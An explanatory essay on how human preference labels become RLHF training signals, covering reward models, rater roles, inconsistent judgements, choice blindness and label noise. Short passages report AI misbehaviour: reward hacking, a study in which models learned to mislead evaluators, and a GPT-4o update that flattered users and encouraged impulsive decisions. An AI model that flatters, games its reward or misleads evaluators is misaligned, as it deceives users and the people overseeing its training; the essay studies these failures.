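# Human Preference Labels as Credible Reports of Private Judgement

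## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

A preference label records which of two outputs from an AI model a person judged to be better. Companies that build language models collect large numbers of these labels and adjust the models to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater is the person who compares the outputs, whether as a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user of the product. The developer is the organisation that collects the labels and trains a model on them.

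The method relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer that they could not define or write. Nobody has a formula for a kind reply, but a reader who sees two replies can usually pick the kinder one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says the main reason to collect preference data is that judging answers is far easier than generating them.

The developer wants to know the rater's private judgement, which is her own evaluation of the outputs. Nobody else observes this judgement, so the developer has to infer it from her click. The click is informative if it depends on her judgement, so that seeing it should change one's beliefs about what she thought. It is credible if the developer has reason, given her incentives, to treat it as evidence of that judgement.

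### One comparison from start to finish

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard sequence. The developer takes a model already trained on a vast body of text and trains it further on a small set of good demonstrations. The model then produces pairs of outputs, which raters compare.

One example is a pair of outputs in Lambert's lecture, though these came from two different commercial models. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser, with a joke about a three-second memory and a hope of fresh flakes. A rater's private judgement might be that A is pretty but stale, and that B is slightly better because it made her smile.

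How much of her judgement a rater can record depends on the interface. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie, and some products have only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on a binary version, with one output marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In that version, "B is slightly better" and "B is far better" become the same record.

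Most developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. To get from labels to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing one output a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(rater chooses B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

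If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the probability that the rater prefers B is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. The probability is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

Training runs this calculation in reverse, starting with the labels and looking for the scores that make them most probable. Each label pushes the gap in favour of the chosen answer, with a force equal to the probability that the current scores give the other answer. At a gap of 1 in favour of B, another label for B pushes with a force of 0.27, while a label for A pushes the other way with a force of 0.73. The pushes cancel out when 73% of the labels favour B. A single mistaken label therefore pushes harder when the scores already favour the right answer than when they favour the wrong one.

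The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to both poems' scores leaves them unchanged. Rawat points out that comparisons can therefore never determine the level of the scores. A rater who thinks both poems are dreadful can give the same labels as one who thinks both are wonderful.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those the raters compared. Without it, training tends to find outputs that score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Ideally, the trained model gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ = 0.5 and the model was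 equally likely to write either poem at the start, the score gap of 1 makes B about 7.4 times as likely as A. That is a split of 88% to 12%, wider than the 73–27 split among the labels.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The developer treats the change in an output's probability, relative to the starting model, as the score in the same Bradley–Terry formula. This makes training simpler but does not improve the quality of the labels, which enter the calculation as before.

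### Judgements without an answer key

For some tasks, the developer can check answers automatically instead of asking a rater, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a maths answer with the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on such checks and notes that they require a verifiable ground truth. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. A few lines of code can decide which of two answers followed that instruction, so the developer doesn't have to pay a rater for the label.

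A rater's judgement is unverifiable when no answer key or later event could test the report. Judging which description of the ocean would better comfort a homesick sailor is one example. Tone is also unverifiable, as is most of what people mean by helpfulness. Acceptable risk is a harder case because later events can seem to settle it. Suppose a hiker asks for a winter route, and one output provides it with warnings while the other urges her to hire a guide. If she takes the route and comes home safely, that does not show that the first output was better, just as a twisted ankle would not have shown that it was worse.

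*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of newer training methods, says programmatic checks cannot evaluate the "vast majority of real-world tasks".

### Who still supplies the labels

Models now do some of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares outputs against a short list of written principles, and its choices replace human labels about harm. Other developers have a model label the pairs without such a list. Rawat observes that these methods change the source of the labels but not the training objective.

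Developers still use human raters. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and says that chats where users left a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or other feedback may also be used in training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the data used in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same line.

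These disclosures establish little more than that developers still use human labels. Anthropic also trains on synthetic data and does not say how much of its preference data came from people. Lambert, who has commissioned such data, calls collecting it the most opaque part of the modern process. He describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the instructions are still being revised. Because the large developers keep both instructions and labels private, outsiders cannot check whether a model reflects what its raters were told to look for.

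Human judgement also enters through rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a model acting as judge uses to score outputs. Sometimes a rubric replaces the rater's click. For the training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated an average of more than seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt across 402 prompts. Other designs still depend on preference labels. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and keeps those that support the original label. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the recorded preference as the ground truth and rewards both the rubric writer and the judge for agreeing with it. If a rater clicked on the wrong poem by mistake, methods like these will favour criteria that make that poem win, and the finished rubric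 may look sensible without containing any sign of the mistake.

### Four ways a label can fail

In the goldfish example, the database now holds the entry "A chosen, B rejected", and the developer wants to know what the rater thought. The entry could mislead the developer in at least four ways.

The rater may have had no settled judgement. Perhaps the two poems seemed much alike to her, and she leaned towards A but would have leaned towards B after lunch. Lambert goes further and says that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the choice is framed.

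A rater may also have a clear judgement but be unable to report it because the designer gave her no way to do so. She might think A is the better verse and B the better joke, or that the two are equally good, but the screen offers only two buttons.

The rater may have pressed the left-hand button without reading the poems to the end, because they were long and she was paid per item. She could have formed a judgement with a minute's attention, but she had no reason to make the effort.

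Finally, she may have misreported on purpose: she may have read both, preferred B, and chosen A because she wants future models to write rhyming couplets, or because someone paid her to. Rawat says developers should expect inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers.

The entry looks the same in all four cases, but the damage differs. Suppose careful and honest raters would choose B 73% of the time, a score gap of 1. Replace a fifth of the labels with coin flips and B's share falls to about 68%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.8. The reward model still ranks the poems correctly and merely understates the difference. Now let that same fifth come from people who always choose A. B's share drops to 58% and the gap to about 0.3. Once such raters supply a third of the labels, A comes out ahead. Coin flips can blur a majority preference but they cannot reverse it, whereas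 a determined minority can. (Carelessness is not always a coin flip, of course. A crowd that always presses the left-hand button does harm of the second sort if the better poem tends to sit on the right.)

The remedies differ too, so a developer who knows only that the labels are noisy doesn't yet know what to fix. A tie button helps a rater whose judgement the answer format distorts, but has no effect on one who isn't reading. Test questions with known answers may expose the rater who isn't reading, but a rater who wants to steer the model can answer them all correctly and lie only on the items that affect training.

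### Honest labels and correct labels

Each of the four failures is different from being wrong. A label is honest if it matches what the rater thinks, and correct if it matches whatever standard the question has. Suppose two outputs recommend different doses of a common medicine, and a rater sincerely believes that the higher dose is right when it is dangerous. If she chooses it, her label is honest but incorrect. Another rater, who presses buttons at random, happens to choose the safe answer. His label is correct, but it carries no information about what he thinks, because his opinion had no effect on which button he pressed.

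An answer key tests only whether a label is correct, so a sincere rater who is mistaken fails and one who guesses correctly passes. Better incentives can at most get raters to say what they think. If what they think is wrong, the developer needs different raters, or the same raters with better information. For the goldfish poems, there may be no standard apart from readers' taste, in which case the most a developer can ask for is an honest answer.

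A rater can truthfully answer several different questions about the same pair of outputs, and it is often unclear which one the developer has asked.

### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible reasons for a developer to take a rater's choice into account. Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Under *evidence*, raters know something the designers don't, either about the world or about what some community believes or prefers, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Under *authority*, raters are entitled to settle the matter because of who they are, much as a small legislature would be. Coyne thinks a lone crowd worker lacks this authority, but a representative group might have it if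 the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

One of his test cases is whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is offensive. Suppose a user asks for a line from a hit song that contains a slur. Output A prints the word and output B masks it with asterisks. The rater isn't bothered by the word and prefers A, but she thinks most people would be offended, and she knows the company likes to mask such words.

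| Her role | The question she should answer | Her honest label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which would the designers choose? | B |
| Evidence, as a judge of the community | Which would most people prefer? | B |
| Evidence, as one member of a sample | Which do I prefer? | A |
| Authority | Which should the model produce? | A, if she would have it follow her taste |

The rater has the same opinion of the two outputs in every row. Her label changes because the question changes, so a developer that mistakes one role for another will misread a truthful rater. Rows that share a letter still differ in what would change the label and how the developer can use it. If the company changed its policy, the extension label would flip, but the estimate of public opinion would not change. A developer can weigh one member of a sample against other evidence, but if it has given raters authority, it cannot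 discard their verdict merely because it disagrees.

The raters' role also determines how to check their work. Testing raters against the designers' own answers makes sense under extension but defeats the purpose under authority, because it removes the people whose independence gave the result its standing. Coyne advises against measuring agreement between raters when they supply evidence about a community's preferences. That seems right when the raters are a sample of the community, since they ought to differ if the community does, but too strong when they are judging what the community prefers, since people estimating the same fact should tend to converge.

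Developers have taken different sides on this, not always openly. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, was "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to screen out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which treats labels as an extension of the researchers' own judgement. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as treating labels as evidence. He recommends splitting the work by kind of question instead of using a single process, with designers' taste setting the model's tone, knowledgeable raters judging medication doses, and a representative body handling political controversies. He concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict.

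Many instructions don't tell raters which role to take. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a conscientious rater could take that as a request for company policy, for public opinion or for her own view. Two such raters might therefore compare the same pair, answer honestly and choose opposite outputs. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but he has not tested it experimentally, and he calls for studies of how instructions affect what raters do.

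## Whether raters have a stable judgement to report

A rater can't report a judgement she doesn't have. Survey researchers faced this problem decades before anyone collected language-model labels. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that, on several issues, their earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered because they were asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick, who studied them in the 1990s, thought people gave them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

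Psychologists who study decisions found a case between having an opinion and having none, which they call a constructed preference. People often form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and a different wording brings different considerations to mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between two programmes against a disease when the outcomes are described as lives saved than when the same outcomes are described as deaths. A constructed preference isn't random, because the reasons behind it are real, but it may not outlast the circumstances that produced it.

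A genuine preference, in this vocabulary, stays the same when the person is asked again later or in different words, and it is consistent with what they think and do elsewhere. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these distinctions to preference labels. They criticize developers for working hard on how to combine labels but hardly at all on whether the labels express preferences. They concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is plainly better. They worry about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters on which a rater may never have had to form a view.

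All three cases can arise with the goldfish poems. One rater has long disliked rhyming couplets and would choose the looser poem every time. Another chooses it because she read it last and the joke is still fresh. A third has no view about either poem and presses a button because the next pair won't load until she does.

The Bradley–Terry model can account for some of this. If a rater would choose poem B in 75% of the circumstances in which someone might ask her, a score gap of 1.1 describes her preference well, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. But the model assigns a gap of zero both to a rater with no opinion and to one who has weighed the poems and found them equal. It also treats all variation as random. If the joke wins only when B comes second, and the interface always puts B second, the reward model will attribute the effect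 of B's position to the poem itself.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Most preference datasets cannot show whether raters contradict themselves, because they seldom contain two judgements of the same output by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two public datasets that contain near-repeats. In PRISM, people talk to several models and score the replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be to answer them. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

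Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the PRISM figure, only 65 involved the same reply, and only 44 involved the same reply from the same model. In more than half of the pairs, a person had scored two different replies to nearly the same prompt, so the figure mixes inconsistent judgement with differences in the quality of the replies.

The 44 are harder to explain away, because their scores differ by 35 points on average. When a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

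Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 contradictions as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings or confusion about the task, and one as a genuine view that had not yet settled. They sorted the cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so their finding that all 18 contradictions over greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes depends heavily on how they defined the term. A rating of 10 for "Hello" could also be a slip of the mouse. They reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Passing those checks makes it unlikely that these raters never read anything, but they could still have had a lapse on a particular item.

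For PluriHarms, where nobody scored an identical prompt twice, the researchers compared reworded versions of the same request. Across three such pairs, 17% of raters' scores moved by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs came out very differently on average. When two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters swung by more than 30 points, yet the mean moved by only one point because the swings cancelled. When two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, 24% swung and the mean fell from 80 to 65. Collecting more raters would fix the first problem but not the second. (A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a difference that this researcher did not.)

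These are all scores, whereas a preference label is a choice between replies. Someone who marks generously on Monday and harshly on Friday may still prefer the same reply on both days. The same people would probably reverse a comparison less often than they contradict their own scores.

### Who is left when inconsistent raters go

If some raters have nothing stable to report, the obvious remedy is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms with a second measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random batch of the prompts she had scored. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme does not help predict her scores. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores had at least some structure.

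Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the high-inconsistency raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. However, the 13 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels contained only consistent raters and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how they get 18.6% from these counts.

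The filter also changes whose opinions count. Inconsistent raters were more permissive. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased and not just noisy. One possible explanation is that people who answer at random drift towards the middle of the scale, which looks permissive if most prompts strike attentive readers as harmful. In that case the filter removes noise. But raters who draw distinctions within a theme could also be measured as inconsistent. Suppose five prompts concern dangerous chemicals. One rater scores them 90, 92, 88, 95 and 91. Another thinks three of them are schoolbook chemistry and gives 10, 80, 15, 90 and 20. She might give the same scores next month, but she is more likely to be dropped because her scores vary far more within the theme. Dropping her would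 raise the average from 67 to 91, even if both raters' judgements were stable.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude a recognisable social group. It does tend to exclude people who see less harm, so a model trained on the remaining labels will probably be more cautious. That extra caution may come from losing those people's judgements rather than from cleaner data. Asking the same people the same questions again would help to separate the two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

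### Choices that raters don't recognise as swapped

People can fail to notice that a choice they made has been switched, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly replaced photographs of faces that people had just chosen with ones they had turned down, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many then explained why they had picked a face they had actually turned down.

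*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same trick with AI outputs. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site where researchers hire study participants, and asked each to choose between the replies in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page appeared in less than a second, showing a single reply and asking for a justification. Six of these pages showed the chosen reply, but the other four showed the rejected one, under a line saying the participant had selected it. Across all participants, there were 200 swaps.

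Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, and 39 of the 50 reported none. The interval assumes the 200 swaps are independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed her a muddled reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

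The experiment doesn't establish that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants chose before the swap, with both replies in front of them, and in ordinary labelling the developer records that first choice. A person can choose for a good reason and then fail to notice a substitution, especially when she has no reason to suspect one. The justifications suggest that many participants retained something of their first judgement. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant made no objection but described the reply she had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Only 42 justifications described the substitute. Another 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"), and the remaining 18 cases were the detected swaps. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without mentioning it at the time, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation when their answers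 to a final questionnaire are included.

Wu would have had to present the same pairs again to find out whether the first choices were arbitrary, and lists that as future work. The experiment does, however, cast doubt on the practice of checking a label by asking for reasons afterwards, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater made the choice she is explaining.

Wu separately tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by flipping a known share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset before training. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model of 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one of 2 billion. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, the usual test of a reward model, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by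 4.5 points with 30%. At 50% the labels carried no information. Picking the reply the reward model scored highest out of 64 was then no better than picking at random, though the highest score kept rising as the number of replies increased.

These percentages are shares of flipped labels, so they are not comparable with the 91%, which is the share of swaps on a later page that went unreported. They also can't be read directly as the share of raters without opinions, because a coin toss gives the opposite of a careful answer only half the time. Flipping 16% of labels therefore does about as much harm as replacing a third of them with coin tosses, and flipping 33% does about as much as replacing two thirds. These flips are added to whatever noise the dataset already had.

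It also matters which labels are wrong. In Wu's test, flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters' views are probably least settled on close pairs. But the test reversed all of those labels, whereas undecided raters would reverse about half.

### Beliefs, stress and the request itself

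Even a thoughtful rater may change her answers without changing her values, for example because her beliefs about the model have changed. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to wobble will prefer the inland road, even if they agree on how much speed and safety matter.

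Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, showed others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and showed a control group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result supports the idea that beliefs matter, but the study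 used driving videos, so we can only guess whether a rater's opinion of a chatbot affects how she compares two of its replies.

Dandekar and colleagues also asked which belief would be best for training. In a simulated grid with a goal and two cliff squares, they generated labels under different assumptions about how often the agent would move at random. For an agent that moved at random half the time, labels based on the true rate led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on no random moves. For an agent that never moved at random, labels based on the true rate led to 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on a 50% rate. But for an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on no random moves did better than labels based on the true rate.

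They also prove a limit on the damage in a simple case with noiseless labels. If the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. At γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement because the agent may face the same decision repeatedly.

Stress may also influence raters' preferences. A rater who has spent weeks reading distressing material might come to prefer outputs that she would have passed over when rested. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift together, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift. Proponents of this hypothesis have set out definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they do not yet have data showing that the effect occurs.

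There is better evidence that people's standards vary with the request. In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 replies from PRISM that 1,396 people had scored. People generally preferred longer replies, and the preference was stronger when the prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic. A rater can want a longer reply about abortion than about the capital of Peru without being inconsistent. This variation is systematic, so a developer could measure it and allow for it.

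### What people say they want and what they reward

Researchers can also use PRISM to compare what people say they value with what they reward. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues designed a measure of each attribute that a program could compute from the text of a reply. For example, they counted cautionary phrases to approximate safety, and numbers and names to approximate factual content. They then checked whether people who said they cared more about an attribute gave higher scores to replies that had more of it.

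On average they did not, at least not detectably. Features the survey hadn't mentioned mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 extra points out of 100, and lists and headings with 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer points, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

The stand-ins were poor, so the missing connection need not mean that people don't know what they want. Participants did not find replies with more cautionary phrases safer, or replies with more numbers and names noticeably more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how strong other participants had found each model on the attribute. With that measure the connection appeared. People who said creativity mattered to them tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. Part of this may reflect the averaging of many people's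 impressions. Still, the connection vanished when each priority was paired with the wrong attribute, so it isn't only that some people are more sensitive to quality in general.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they made up their preferences each time.

The study also offers a warning about how to look for stable preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated that people differ in their taste for length by enough that, if tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies, other things being equal. Yet when they split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated her taste from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. On its face that looks like Converse's finding. They then simulated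 people whose tastes were stable by construction, with the same amount of data per person, and the correlation still came out at only 0.04. Participants had a median of six conversations, which is too few to pin down an individual's taste even if she has one. (The estimate of how much people differ depends on the statistical model; a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it for length.)

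### Sincere labels from misinformed raters

A judgement can be stable and sincere and still rest on a mistake about the output. Raters often don't have time to check a claim, so they rely on cues. In PRISM, people judged longer replies to be more factual and informative. Chen and colleagues did not check the facts, so some of those replies may have deserved that judgement. But they cite earlier research in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were and preferred answers that agreed with their own views. A rater who wants the truth but takes confidence as a sign of it will consistently choose the confident error, so asking her again won't expose the problem.

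Training makes this worse because it optimises for whatever raters approve of, and a reply that merely sounds right can be easier to produce than a correct one. Suppose raters slightly prefer replies that flatter them, so that the flattering version of a reply wins 57% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.3. If the model was equally likely to write either version before training, and the penalty for drifting from that starting point is weak (λ = 0.1), the optimal trained model writes the flattering version about 95% of the time. Wu cites research by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead the people evaluating them.

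OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own account, and it also suspected other changes in the update, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

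Most of the users who clicked were presumably sincere in saying they liked the reply they had just read, but their clicks could not show whether the advice would still look good to them a month later. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it.

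## How much information one comparison carries

Even when a rater has a settled, well-informed judgement about two replies and reports it honestly, her label can take only two values. It therefore carries at most one bit of information, enough to settle one yes-or-no question. It usually carries much less, because raters misclick and read hurriedly.

### Labels that sometimes flip

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed how to analyse messages sent through a noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line. The same theory applies to a judgement that reaches the developer through an unreliable label. The relevant quantity is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the label reduces the developer's uncertainty about the judgement. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin.

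In the simplest case, either reply is equally likely to be the one the rater prefers, and her label comes out reversed with probability p. The label then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With no flips, the label carries one bit. When 10% of labels flip, the entropy H is 0.47 bits and 0.53 bits remain. At 25%, 0.19 bits remain, and at 50% the label is random and carries no information.

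A 10% error rate destroys almost half the information because the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, so every label becomes less trustworthy. If one label in ten went missing instead, the average would be 0.9 bits per label, because the other nine would still be reliable. A rater who always pressed the wrong button would supply a full bit per label if the developer knew she did this.

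Extra labels for the same comparison recover some of the information lost to flipped labels. If three raters share a judgement and their labels flip independently, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, and 15.6% of the time at 25%.

A small repeat test gives a rough idea of real flip rates. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged 75 pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. If each person had a fixed judgement and every label had the same independent chance p of flipping, the two labels would agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 68% then implies that p is 20%, so each label carries 0.28 bits. With so few comparisons, the true flip rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The scale also included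 "about the same", so some changes may have been to or from a tie.

Flips are more likely on some pairs than others, however. In that study, judgements of "slightly better" held up so much worse than judgements of "much better" that the researchers used only the second kind to test models. The Bradley–Terry model can explain this, since it predicts frequent reversals when two scores are close. But raters may also reverse themselves because they overlook a large difference.

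### Differences that raters overlook

Suppose raters compare two goldfish poems that are about equally good, and two summaries of a tenancy agreement, one of which gets the notice period wrong in its last paragraph. If most raters skim the summaries, both comparisons may split close to 50–50. The Bradley–Terry model will then treat both as near-ties, even though a tenant who relies on the incorrect summary could lose a month's rent.

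Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a formula that covers both comparisons:

log-odds of choosing B over A = η + βΔ

The log-odds of a choice with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two replies' scores. Here Δ is the considered difference in quality, which is the difference the rater would find if she took in everything relevant and judged it by the standard the developer intends. The attention multiplier β, which is zero or more, scales how strongly Δ affects her choices. The last term, η, is a default that pulls her towards one reply regardless of Δ, such as a habit of choosing replies with bullet points or the reply on the left.

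The poems have a small Δ, while the summaries have a large Δ and a small β. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 1 for the poems, and Δ is 2 and β is 0.05 for the summaries, the log-odds are 0.1 in both cases, so the better text wins 52.5% of the time.

The formula comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which finding things out is costly and people decide how much of it to do. The rater weighs the benefit of choosing well against a cost κ for each unit of information she acquires. Her best policy produces choices of the form above, with β = 1/κ. If checking a difference becomes twice as expensive, β halves. The default in this theory is her overall tendency to choose one side before she has looked at the evidence, which is why it adds to the log-odds instead of multiplying Δ. Xing treats the formula as an assumption that the theory motivates, because the derivation holds exactly only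 under further conditions. In practice β also absorbs skill and eyesight, so a low value doesn't imply laziness. (A rater who stops reading altogether to save effort has a β of zero, and pay can affect that.)

There is some direct evidence that raters miss parts of what they compare. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which 300 people compared pairs of replies in a window that blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Participants read the openings of replies but skipped more and more words towards the end, especially in the reply they went on to reject, and they often decided before they had finished reading. On average they rested the mouse on only 55% of the words in the replies, although that figure understates their reading because people pass quickly over words like "a"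 and "the".

An error in the last paragraph is therefore easier to miss than one in the first. De Langis and colleagues found no sign that people who covered less of the text disagreed more. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who all stop reading at the same point will miss the same error and agree with each other. The blurred window also makes reading slower than usual, which may have encouraged people to skip. A rater who notices an oddity may still choose the reply that contains it. In one pair about flavouring beef patties, a participant lingered on the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose that reply.

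### One split, several explanations

If a developer collected thousands of labels for a single pair, it would know the log-odds almost exactly, but it still would not know Δ, because many combinations of the three terms produce the same total. For example, if 73% of raters choose B, the log-odds are about 1, but the labels don't show which combination produced that total.

| What is going on | Δ | β | η | η + βΔ |
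|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better and raters notice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B is far better but raters notice little of the difference | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| The replies are equally good and raters favour B's format | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A is better but B's format outweighs the difference | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No number of extra labels on the pair would help to choose between the rows. Xing proves that the same is true of whole datasets: for any set of considered scores, there are defaults that make those scores fit the observed choices perfectly. If defaults are ruled out, the majority must favour the better reply, but the sizes of the gaps remain undetermined. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A larger reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

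If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are the considered scores multiplied by β. They still rank the replies correctly, and the developer can correct for the scale when it sets the penalty λ in the last stage of training. The harm comes from attention that varies between pairs, and from defaults.

Some defaults cannot be detected from the labels alone. If a rater's choices give every reply with bullet points the same bonus, the Bradley–Terry model will fit those choices perfectly, with scores equal to the considered quality plus the bonus. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured the extra points that people give to longer replies in the PRISM data. These points could be a default of this kind or could reflect real extra content, and the choices alone cannot be used to tell which. A developer needs other information, such as an expert check of whether the longer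 replies are more accurate.

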